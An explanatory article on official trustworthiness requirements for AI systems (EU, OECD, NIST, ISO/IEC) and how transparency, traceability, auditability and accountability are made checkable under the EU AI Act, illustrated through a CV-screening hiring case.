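# Trustworthiness requirements for AI systems: how they are put into practice, and the case against the checklist

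## What is a trustworthiness requirement?

A trustworthiness requirement is a condition that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, must meet to count as trustworthy. Governments, international bodies and standards organisations have published lists of such conditions since the late 2010s. Most of the lists include safety, security, privacy, fairness, transparency and some form of human accountability. Many are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act makes several of the conditions legal duties for certain systems.

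Suppose, for example, that a software company sells an employer a system that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. The software company is the provider, the organisation that places the system on the market, and the employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Four hundred people apply for a post. The system compares each CV with those of people the employer hired in the past, scores it and ranks the applicants. A recruiter reads only the top thirty CVs. The recruiter depends on the ranking being good. So do the applicants, but they did not choose the system, cannot inspect it and may not know that it exists. An applicant who is ranked 212th and rejected cannot tell whether the cause was a weak CV or a file format that the software misread.

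### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude of depending on someone or something that could let you down. Many philosophers add an expectation of goodwill or commitment, which would explain why people feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise but only annoyed when a car won't start. Reliance means depending on something to behave as predicted, with no expectation about its motives. The recruiter may rely on the ranking in this sense, because it has turned up decent candidates before.

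Trustworthiness means deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it. People often misjudge who deserves it, trusting swindlers and distrusting honest strangers. Philosophers dispute whether software can deserve trust or only reliance, but official bodies still apply the word "trustworthy" to AI systems.

### The European list

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, released draft ethics guidelines in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. It presented the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April 2019. According to the guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, respecting the laws and regulations that apply to it; ethical, respecting ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and in the social setting where people use it. A system can have one of these qualities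 without the others. A CV-screening system might break no law and still treat applicants badly, or it might be built with excellent intentions and still fail on any CV with an unusual layout.

The group then set out seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: the system should help people make informed decisions, and people should supervise it. A person might step in on each decision ("human-in-the-loop"), watch the system run and intervene when necessary ("human-on-the-loop"), or keep control over whether and how to use it at all ("human-in-command").
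- Technical robustness and safety: the system should be secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the organisation should protect personal data, look after the quality and integrity of the data, and control who has access to it.
- Transparency: the data, the system and the business model behind it should be open to view. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and should get explanations suited to them.
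- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system should avoid unfair bias and be accessible to people with disabilities, and those with a stake in it should have a part in its development and use.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system should benefit people in general, including future generations, and its makers should consider its effects on society and the environment.
- Accountability: someone should be responsible for the system and its outcomes, outsiders should be able to assess it, and people whom it harms should have a way to obtain redress.

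These requirements are of different kinds. Accuracy is a property of the software, and an engineer can measure it by running the system on cases with known answers. Redress depends on the organisation, so testing the ranking model won't show whether a rejected applicant can complain to someone with the power to reopen the file. The expert group nonetheless presented all seven as requirements for AI systems, which can suggest that trustworthiness is a property of a product, like a car's top speed.

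The guidelines also contained an assessment list, a set of questions meant to help organisations put each requirement into practice. The group trialled it from June to December 2019 and released the final version in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. The European Commission itself calls the list a self-assessment "checklist", so the word did not originate with the critics.

### The OECD, NIST and ISO/IEC

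Six weeks after the European guidelines appeared, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted a shorter list of five principles in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). AI should contribute to people's well-being and to inclusive, sustainable growth. Those who build and run it should respect the law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy. They should be open about their systems and able to explain the outputs. The systems should be robust, secure and safe, and someone should be accountable for them. The Recommendation has no legal force, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to carry it out. It defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions,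 content, recommendations or decisions, which includes a program that ranks CVs.

The two lists cover much the same ground, but the OECD's is more specific about who has to do what. In its summary of the European accountability requirement, the Commission calls for "mechanisms" without specifying who must supply them. The OECD addressed its principle to "AI actors", the people and organisations with an active role in a system's life cycle, and made them accountable according to their roles. In the hiring case, the provider would answer for the model and the employer for how it uses the ranking. The OECD also specified whom transparency should serve. Actors should make people aware that they are interacting with an AI system, including at work. Where feasible and useful, they should explain in plain language what led to an output. They should also give anyone adversely affected enough information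 to challenge the output, which is much more useful to the applicant in 212th place than a technical description of the model.

The American counterpart is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: they are valid and reliable; safe; able to withstand attacks and recover from failures; protective of privacy; fair, with harmful bias kept under control; accountable and transparent; and explainable and interpretable. Validity, meaning whether a system does its job, has no heading of its own in the European list. A CV ranker that encrypts every file and never crashes is still worthless if its scores have nothing to do with how people perform at work. Human oversight and the environment have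 headings in the European list but not in NIST's.

According to NIST's website, version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* is under revision. The agency has also continued to build on it, publishing a supplement on generative AI in July 2024 and, in April 2026, a concept note for another on critical infrastructure such as power and water. The revision is partly political. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The OECD had done the opposite with its similar list in May 2024, adding language on misinformation and disinformation and an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. The contents of these lists therefore depend partly on what governments want from AI, as well as on what engineers know about it.

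An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. The lawyer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay the same for now. American material on trustworthy AI may therefore appear under the newer term, as it does on NIST's general topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017).

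The two main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), define trustworthiness more abstractly. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology in general, defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The bodies' joint committee on information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, collected contributions and based this wording on what they had in common. ISO (2022) still lists the specification as published, with a periodic review at its closing stage.

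A note to the definition lists fifteen example characteristics, including accuracy, controllability, privacy, robustness, safety and transparency. Fairness is not among them, but the list is not meant to be exhaustive, and the relevant characteristics vary with the product and sector. Another note applies the term to organisations as well as to products and data.

The definition uses the word "verifiable", which ISO/IEC explains as including measurability and proof by objective evidence. In ordinary speech, a person can deserve trust without being able to prove it. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a CV-screening system that treats everyone impeccably but keeps no records and permits no tests does not count as trustworthy. This rule is sensible for buyers and regulators, who have to decide on evidence, but it replaces the question of whether something deserves trust with the question of whether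 someone can demonstrate that it does.

The other feature is the reference to stakeholders' expectations, which can conflict. The employer wants a good shortlist by Friday, while the applicants want someone to consider them on their merits. A system could demonstrably meet the employer's expectations and fail to meet the applicants'. The OECD counts everyone an AI system affects, directly or indirectly, as a stakeholder, so under its definition the applicants' expectations belong in the assessment too. But neither body gives a rule for deciding whose expectations should take priority.

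The lists also don't specify how much of each quality is enough. ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) covers ways to establish trust through transparency, explainability and controllability, and ways to assess qualities such as accuracy and safety, but it explicitly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope. An employer can learn from these documents that its system for ranking candidates should be accurate and fair, but not how many good candidates the system may miss or how large a gap between the rankings of men and women is acceptable.

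### Transparency, traceability, auditability and accountability

Four of the terms on or related to these lists are mainly about whether anyone can find out how well a system performs, and what happens afterwards. Much of the argument over checklists depends on these terms.

Transparency means making information about a system, its data and its use available to those who need it. For the applicants, that might mean being told that software will rank their CVs and what it looks for. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a system was built and how it behaved, using records made at the time. If an applicant complains in June about a rejection in March, traceability lets the employer establish which version of the model produced the score and what data went into it.

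Auditability refers to the features of a system and its organisation that let someone else examine it, such as access to the model for testing, documents an outsider can follow, and staff whose job includes answering questions. Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. An employer is accountable in this sense if it has to justify its screening to a court or an equality regulator, but publishing a statement of values is not enough.

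Official documents disagree about how traceability, transparency and accountability relate. The European expert group put traceability under transparency and auditability under accountability. The OECD moved its text on traceability into the accountability principle in 2024, judging that it fit better there. NIST joins "accountable and transparent" into a single characteristic. ISO/IEC gives accountability two meanings. For systems, it means that an action can be traced uniquely to whoever or whatever performed it. In governance, it means an organisation's obligation to account for its activities, accept responsibility and disclose the results. A log showing that a particular user account rejected applicant 212 at 4.15 on a Tuesday would provide accountability in the systems sense, even if nobody had to justify the rejection. A claim that a product "meets the accountability requirement" can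 therefore mean that an organisation must answer for what the product does, or only that actions can be traced.

### The policy premise

Governments drew up these lists to prevent harm, but they also expected trustworthiness to bring economic benefits. In draft guidelines published by the European Commission in December 2018, the expert group wrote that an ethical approach "will generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI", and it hoped that Europe could make ethics into a distinctive brand. The OECD called the trustworthiness of AI systems a key factor in their adoption and spoke of making it "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". NIST expected better risk management to "enhance trustworthiness, and in turn, cultivate public trust". All three assumed that people would trust more trustworthy systems more, and therefore use them more.

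This premise combines two claims that need different evidence. The claim that meeting the requirements makes a system trustworthy is partly a matter of definition. If "trustworthy" means "meets the listed requirements", the claim is true but uninformative. If it has its ordinary meaning of deserving trust, somebody has to show that systems that satisfy the list fail people less often, or less badly, than systems that don't. For the CV screener, that would mean checking whether it still ranks good applicants at the bottom, rather than relying on its documentation.

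The claim that people will then trust the system is about their psychology and circumstances. Applicants would have to hear that the employer's system meets the requirements, believe whoever tells them, and care about those requirements more than about, say, a friend's bad experience with a similar product. Whether people will use the system is a separate question, and use is weak evidence of trust. The employer may buy the system because it saves two weeks of reading, and applicants may submit to it because they need a job.

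Either claim could be true without the other. People who have read about worse screeners might distrust one that was carefully built and honestly tested. The opposite case is more troubling for policy. If a certificate or logo raises people's confidence in a system that does not deserve it, the requirements will have made them more likely to rely on a system that could fail them.

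## How are transparency, traceability, auditability and accountability meant to make AI trustworthy?

Keeping logs, publishing a description of the model and letting inspectors test it improve an AI system, if at all, by influencing the people behind it. None of these measures directly makes a CV-screening system rank applicants better, but a provider that expects somebody to discover the system's bad rankings and hold it responsible has a reason to find and fix them first.

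The four requirements are meant to work in sequence. Traceability means keeping records that let someone reconstruct what the system and its users did. Transparency and auditability give outsiders the disclosure and access they need to examine those records and the system itself. Accountability means that a body with the power to judge and punish then decides whether the conduct was acceptable, and the prospect of that decision gives the provider its reason to behave well.

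### Accountable to whom?

Most writers on AI accountability take their model from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In this model, an actor owes an account of its conduct to a body called a forum (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025, *Accountability Capture*). First the actor explains and justifies its conduct, then the forum asks questions and passes judgement, and finally the actor may face consequences.

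The forum can be a court, a regulator, a professional body or a manager. One organisation can be an actor in one relationship and a forum in another. The employer in the hiring example answers to courts and regulators for how it treats applicants. It is also a forum for the provider, because it can demand explanations and cancel the contract. The rejected applicant can start the process with a complaint but depends on a forum to impose any penalty.

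When two companies are involved, each may blame the other. The provider can say that the employer chose the settings, and the employer can say that it only bought the software. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal written for the Council of Europe, calls what is missing in such a dispute "answerability", meaning a human chain of responsibility that shows who is accountable for an automated outcome.

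### From records to consequences

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argued in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that traceability means establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. A log might show that applicant 212 scored 41 out of 100. To make the system traceable in Kroll's sense, the companies would also need to show who decided to train the model on the employer's past hires, and why they thought those hires were a good guide. Kroll compared how policy documents around the world describe traceability, derived software requirements from them, and found that some requirements had no adequate tool.

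Chappidi and colleagues draw a useful distinction between records from a system, such as logs of what it did on a given day, and records about it, such as test results, risk assessments and staff training manuals. The hiring case needs both kinds, and they sit in different places:

| Record | Who holds it | What it can establish | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the training data | Provider | Whether the past hires resemble today's applicants | Employer, before buying |
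| Test results | Provider | Which kinds of CV the system handles badly | Employer or regulator |
| Log of scores, model version and extracted text | Employer | What the system did with each CV | Employer, regulator or court |
| Record of the recruiter's actions | Employer | Which CVs a person read | Employer's managers, regulator or court |
| Notice that software ranks the CVs | Employer and applicants | Whether applicants knew enough to object | Applicants, by complaining |

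*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation software, draws on earlier work by Singh, Cobbe and Norval, who argued that accountability requires following data across organisations as well as inspecting the model. For example, a CV might pass through a job board and a file converter before it reaches the ranking model. If the converter scrambles the CV, inspecting the model will not reveal the fault.

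For an AI system to be auditable, someone has to be able to examine it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how a system works. A provider could publish almost nothing about its model but give an inspector full access under a confidentiality agreement. Its system would be less transparent but easier to audit than one whose provider publishes a long description of the model and refuses to let anyone test it.

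Suppose applicant 212 submitted a two-column CV. The employer's notice explained that software ranks the CVs and how to complain, so the applicant complains to the employer. The employer checks its log and finds the score, the model version and the text extracted from the CV. Ten years of work experience are missing from the extracted text. The employer asks the software provider for its test results and learns that nobody tested two-column CVs. The applicant also complains to the data protection authority, which can demand the records and fine companies that handle personal data inaccurately. The authority orders the employer to search the log for other CVs with missing text. The employer threatens to switch providers.

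So far the chain has only repaired damage. It makes AI systems more trustworthy if the provider starts testing unusual CVs before each release because of what one untested layout cost it, or if a rival starts doing so after reading about the fine.

### Removing one link at a time

Without the log, the employer can run the applicant's CV through the system again, but the provider may have updated the model since March, and the new version might read the file without error. Nobody can then show what happened the first time, which leaves only the applicant's account and the company's.

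False records may be worse, because they look like evidence. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, recruited through an online platform. Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues making mass changes to data so that it met their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. But 58% said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of them thought the change was positive. These are self-reports from a small sample, but the altered data shows how a forum can do its job properly and still reach the wrong answer because the records it was given are false.

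If the employer keeps good records but never tells applicants about the software, no one reads the records. Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where public bodies used algorithms to flag possible welfare and benefits fraud. According to Verma and colleagues, citizens did not know that an algorithm was scoring them and could not see their scores. More than 20,000 families were falsely accused of fraud in the national childcare benefits system, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

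Sometimes people know about a system but cannot examine it. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and its maker keeps the formula secret. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared scores with later outcomes and found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black people high-risk about twice as often as white people. The company disputed the charge of bias. The journalists could look for bias using outcome data, but a defendant who wanted to contest their own score still couldn't check how the tool had produced it.

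An examiner also needs a standard to judge by. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper about software engineering with AI agents, points out that nothing in a traced record determines whether the recorded conduct was justified. The employer's log can prove that the recruiter read thirty out of 400 CVs, but somebody with authority has to judge whether thirty was enough for fair hiring.

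An employer can ignore a critical report from a regulator that has no power to impose consequences, but bad publicity can sometimes have the effect of a sanction. Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial systems that classify people's gender from photographs. IBM's system misclassified about 35% of dark-skinned women, against 1% of light-skinned men. The researchers had no special access and no power to punish anyone, yet IBM released more diverse training data and improved its algorithms, and Microsoft also reported upgrades. Publicity probably works less well on a company that sells CV screening, because its customers are employers, while its errors affect applicants.

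Verma and colleagues also describe a case in which the whole chain worked. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, helped check student grants with a simple scoring rule based on a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. The agency gave data and documents to outside auditors, who found that the rule discriminated indirectly against students with a non-European migration background. The minister apologised in 2024, and the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. The case shows that auditability can expose discrimination and lead to redress, but also that this can take a long time, since even a rule with only three factors was used for eleven years.

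### Datasheets, model cards, system cards and AI Cards

Developers can record and disclose facts about AI in several standard documents. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed one of the earliest in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), borrowing the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing their characteristics. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. A datasheet for the CV screener's training data would show whose careers the model learned from.

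A model card describes the trained model's intended uses, uses to avoid, test data, results and known limitations. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups, because a good average can hide poor performance for some of them. An employer could then see from the card whether the ranking model is less accurate for applicants over fifty.

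System cards cover a whole product, including the filters and other safeguards around the model, and usually report the developer's safety tests. Companies do not use the terms "model card" and "system card" consistently. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online catalogue, lists 28 model and system cards from nine developers, covering models released between April 2025 and September 2026. The card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about 28,000 words long.

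Delaram Golpayegani and colleagues proposed AI Cards in 2024 with the EU's AI Act in mind. Each card describes one intended use of an AI system, including the system's technical specification, the context of use and how risks are managed, in versions for people and for computers. Describing a single use suits the hiring case, because a model that ranks warehouse applicants tolerably may rank nurses very badly.

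In Chappidi and colleagues' terms, all four documents are records about a system. Developers normally write them about their own work. The documents help an employer decide what to buy and a regulator decide what to ask, but none of them contains applicant 212's score.

### What developers disclose

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe the third and latest edition in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Of its 100 indicators, each worth one point, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. For example, a developer earns a point for disclosing how much energy the final training run used,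 and another for disclosing a policy for protecting whistleblowers.

The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public information. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then respond with corrections and further disclosures, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

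Even so, the average was only 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed most about safeguards for downstream use, release practices and acceptable-use policies, and least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points. Twelve of the thirteen companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader cannot tell how much of a good score comes from memorized answers. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had added during training, and three of those published evidence of how well the safeguards worked.

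The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, but the method changed both times. In 2024 companies began submitting their own reports, and could earn points for facts they had never published. In 2025 the team rewrote the criteria and made some stricter, leaving only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. The harder test explains part of the fall in 2025, but part reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies willing to submit reports also fell from fourteen to seven. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives Meta's score as 60 in 2024 and 31 in 2025, though the change of criteria affects that comparison too.

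Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from revealing their training data, and that companies that report risks could expose themselves to liability. The threat of consequences should make a provider behave better, but where disclosure is voluntary, it can also make the provider disclose less. Buyers may encourage disclosure. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned around five times as many points on data, computing and other inputs as the rest. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions, though it is hard to be sure with only four companies.

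Smaller developers mostly publish on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models there had a model card, with a median length of 238 words. *What's Documented in AI?* (2024), which analysed 32,111 cards, found that developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

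More recent figures depend heavily on the method of measurement. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automated tool to build an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model, for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average model had only 19.5% of the model-card information the tool checks for, and about 39% of models declared a dataset. The tool may miss a limitation that a developer described in ordinary prose. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 model cards by category and found fuller documentation, with more than 90% covering the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. But only about 60% mentioned uses to avoid, and about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can understand the model's workings.

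Popular models tend to be better documented. The 18 popular model cards sampled in *Learning From the Best* (2026) had a median length of about 1,040 words, and 12 of them discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. An employer choosing a well-known model will probably find some documentation, but there is a fair chance that it won't cover the limits that matter for hiring.

### Seeing is not governing

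Fuller cards may not solve the problem. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, argued that the ideal of transparency depends on two inferences: that people who can see inside a system will understand it, and that people who understand it can govern it. Either inference can fail. An organisation can bury an important fact under a mass of documents. Even a system's engineers may be unable to explain a particular output, and the system may change after someone has inspected it. Exposure also achieves little when the people exposed have no reason to care. Transparency can also shift the work of finding, interpreting and acting on information onto individuals, who have to do it by themselves.

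If applicant 212 received the model's entire code and every number inside it, they still would not know why their CV ranked so low, and they could not make the employer reread it. Ananny and Crawford recommended looking across systems as well as inside them, at the people and institutions that give a ranking its effect. In the hiring case, this would mean asking why one recruiter has 400 CVs to deal with and who decided that thirty was enough.

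Defenders of disclosure can accept nearly all of this and still hold that disclosure is necessary, though not sufficient. Bovens's model already allows for this by requiring a forum as well as an account. Looking across a system also takes information about contracts, staffing and decisions, which organisations often keep to themselves. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because the people who deploy it have always made assumptions and decided that it was good enough for some purpose. They can disclose those assumptions and decisions in plain language, even when nobody can explain the calculations.

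The reply is right about individual cases, since Applicant 212 cannot show what went wrong without the employer's log. For patterns across groups, "necessary" is too strong, because Gender Shades found large differences in error rates without the companies' help. Ananny and Crawford's criticism does apply to disclosure that has no forum, which may be common. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, 87% of respondents said their organisations automatically recorded information about their systems, but only 11% had ever received a query or challenge about those records from outside.

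## How does a requirement become something that can be checked?

An inspector cannot check whether a company has "ensured traceability" until somebody specifies what the company should record, how long it should keep the records and who should be able to use them. Supplying those details is part of operationalising a requirement, which means turning it into actions, records or measurements that someone can check. In the European Union, an expert panel wrote the principle, legislators then made part of it a legal duty, and standards committees are now writing the technical detail that software companies will build into their products.

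A requirement usually gets narrower as it gets easier to check. Traceability is a good example because nearly every step in the process has an official text.

### Traceability, from principle to log entry

In its 2019 guidelines, the expert group asked organisations to document the data and processes behind a system's decisions "to the best possible standard", including the methods of gathering and labelling data, the algorithms used and the decisions themselves. The group wanted these records so that people could find out why a decision was wrong and prevent similar mistakes. For the CV-screening system, such records would cover almost anything applicant 212 might want to know. But a company could hardly fail to meet this requirement, since the guidelines set no minimum, format or period for keeping the records.

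The EU's 2020 self-assessment list turned this sentence into questions, including whether the organisation can trace which data led to a particular decision, whether it can trace which model or rules did, and whether it has adequate logging practices. Questions about particular decisions are much easier to test. The employer can pick applicant 212 and try to find out which version of the model produced the score of 41. However, the questions on traceability leave out how people gathered and labelled the data, and the aim of finding out why a decision was wrong. The organisation also decides for itself what counts as "adequate".

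The AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon's copy of the provision, lists three purposes the logs must serve: helping people spot situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after selling it, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

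An inspector can check whether the software keeps a log, as Article 12 requires. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. But Article 12 covers only what a machine can record automatically. The decision to train the model on the employer's past hires was made in a meeting, so it will not appear in any log. Article 11 partly fills this gap by requiring technical documentation of how the provider developed the system.

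Article 12 also does not specify what most logs must contain. It lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act contains no similar list for software that ranks CVs.

A draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, is supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, opened it for comment on 28 May 2026. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) defines traceability as the "ability to trace the AI system and its history", including its specification, development, testing, operation and retirement. A note gives a narrower meaning for Article 12. Using only the automatic logs,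 a public authority or the provider should be able to reconstruct enough of how the system was functioning to verify that it was operating as the version placed on the market and that it stayed within its intended purpose.

An engineer could design a test for that. Unlike the earlier texts, the definition also specifies who does the verifying. But it leaves out the applicant and the employer, and it replaces finding out why a decision was wrong with checking whether the system ran as sold. In Applicant 212's case, the software dropped ten years of work experience from a two-column CV, but the version on the market always did that, and ranking CVs was its intended purpose. The log could therefore show that the system conformed fully and that it ruined the application.

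Other parts of the draft may catch the error. The draft repeats Article 12's purposes for logging, which include identifying situations that could lead to a risk. It defines harm to include interference with fundamental rights, even when the person affected is unaware of it. Its definition of an event covers an expected change that does not happen, so a log could record that the software looked for a work history and found none after 2014. But the provider has to think of this hazard first, and the provider in the example never tested two-column CVs. The draft also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, which should at least help after the first complaint.

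The provider must also decide how much traceability is appropriate, using a table that ties extra duties to features of the possible harm. Under one entry, if any harm the provider has identified would be irreversible, the provider must ensure that the logs last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. It is not obvious how this applies to hiring, since Applicant 212 can apply elsewhere but someone else now has this job. If the provider decides that the harm is reversible, the logs may disappear after six months. That is long enough for a complaint in June about a rejection in March, but not for a pattern that emerges slowly. The Dutch student finance agency, for example, used its discriminatory scoring rule for eleven years.

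The log entry itself comes last. The draft refers to an international standard on AI logging, and ISO/IEC (2025) includes in its own draft of that standard an example of how to structure the information. An entry for applicant 212 might contain the following:

| Field | Entry | What someone can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time of scoring | 10 March 2026, 09:02 | Whether the score came before the recruiter's decision |
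| Model version | 4.2.1 | Whether this was the version the provider had assessed |
| Input file | Reference number and digital fingerprint of the CV | Whether anyone changed the file later |
| Extracted text | 310 words; no employment after 2014 | Whether the software read the whole CV |
| Warning | Work history shorter than expected; no alert sent | Whether the system detected the problem and told anyone |
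| Output | Score 41, rank 212 of 400 | Whether the same model gives the same score again |
| Human action | CV not opened; rejected 16:15 by user HR-07 | Whether a person looked before rejecting |

Every line of the log is easy to check, and anyone reading them together would have found the fault in minutes. The lines do not show why the employer thought its past hires were a good guide, or why one recruiter had time for only thirty CVs. The log also reduces the applicants' privacy, because it holds personal data about 400 people. Deleting the CVs sooner would protect them, but then nobody could rerun the scoring.

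### The legal machinery

The duty to keep logs applies to the hiring example because CV-sorting software for recruitment is a high-risk use, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary of the law. The law itself lists such uses in Annex III. A provider can sometimes argue that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, which includes ranking applicants by their careers.

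High-risk systems must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system, which is the set of policies, procedures and reviews a company uses to make sure it complies with the law. The table below pairs these articles with their European standards, using the numbers in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list that Luxembourg's standards authorities published in July 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

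| Article | Duty | In the hiring case | European standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | List the ways the ranking could harm applicants, and reduce them | prEN 18228 |
| 10 | Use suitable data and examine it for bias | Check whether past hires give a distorted picture of good employees | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 |
| 11 | Write technical documentation | Describe how the model works and how the provider tested it | Not a separate item in the Commission's request |
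| 12 | Build in automatic logging | Record scores, model versions and unreadable CVs | prEN 18229-1 |
| 13 | Give deployers the information they need | Tell the employer which CVs the system handles badly | prEN 18229-2 |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | Let the recruiter question and override a score | prEN 18229-3 |
| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measure the errors and protect the model from tampering | prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, and others |
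| 17 | Run a quality management system | Give staff responsibility for all of the above | EN 18286 |

The European Union has long regulated toys, machinery and medical devices in this way. Legislators set broad requirements, standards bodies write the details, and companies may follow the standards or find another way to comply. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that anyone who follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities.

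If the Commission cites the logging standard and the provider follows it, an authority that considers the CV screener's logs too thin would have to prove that they do not meet Article 12. If the provider had designed its own logs, it would have to show that they do. The standard is voluntary, but this gives companies a strong reason to treat it as the meaning of the law.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system complies. Among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body, called a notified body. Even then, providers may do the assessment themselves if they follow the relevant harmonised standards in full. AI in products such as medical devices goes through that product's own assessment procedure. The provider of a CV screener always assesses its own system. It checks its quality management system against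 Article 17 and its technical documentation against Articles 9 to 15, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

The mark on a CV screener reflects only the provider's own judgment until a market surveillance authority checks the system. Authorities can demand documents and logs, and breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

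### The standards and the timetable in late 2026

The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a new one of August 2025. In October 2025 they took the unusual step of allowing themselves to skip the final vote on a draft if national members respond positively to it, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They can then publish the standard and leave the comments for its next version.

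The first result was EN 18286:2026, a standard on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates its legal effect from 14 October. When the Parliament updated its briefing a week later, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the AI Act, and the others were still in development.

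The cited standard therefore concerns how a provider organises itself to manage its compliance. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, on risk, data, logs, human oversight and accuracy, but the standards for those articles are still missing.

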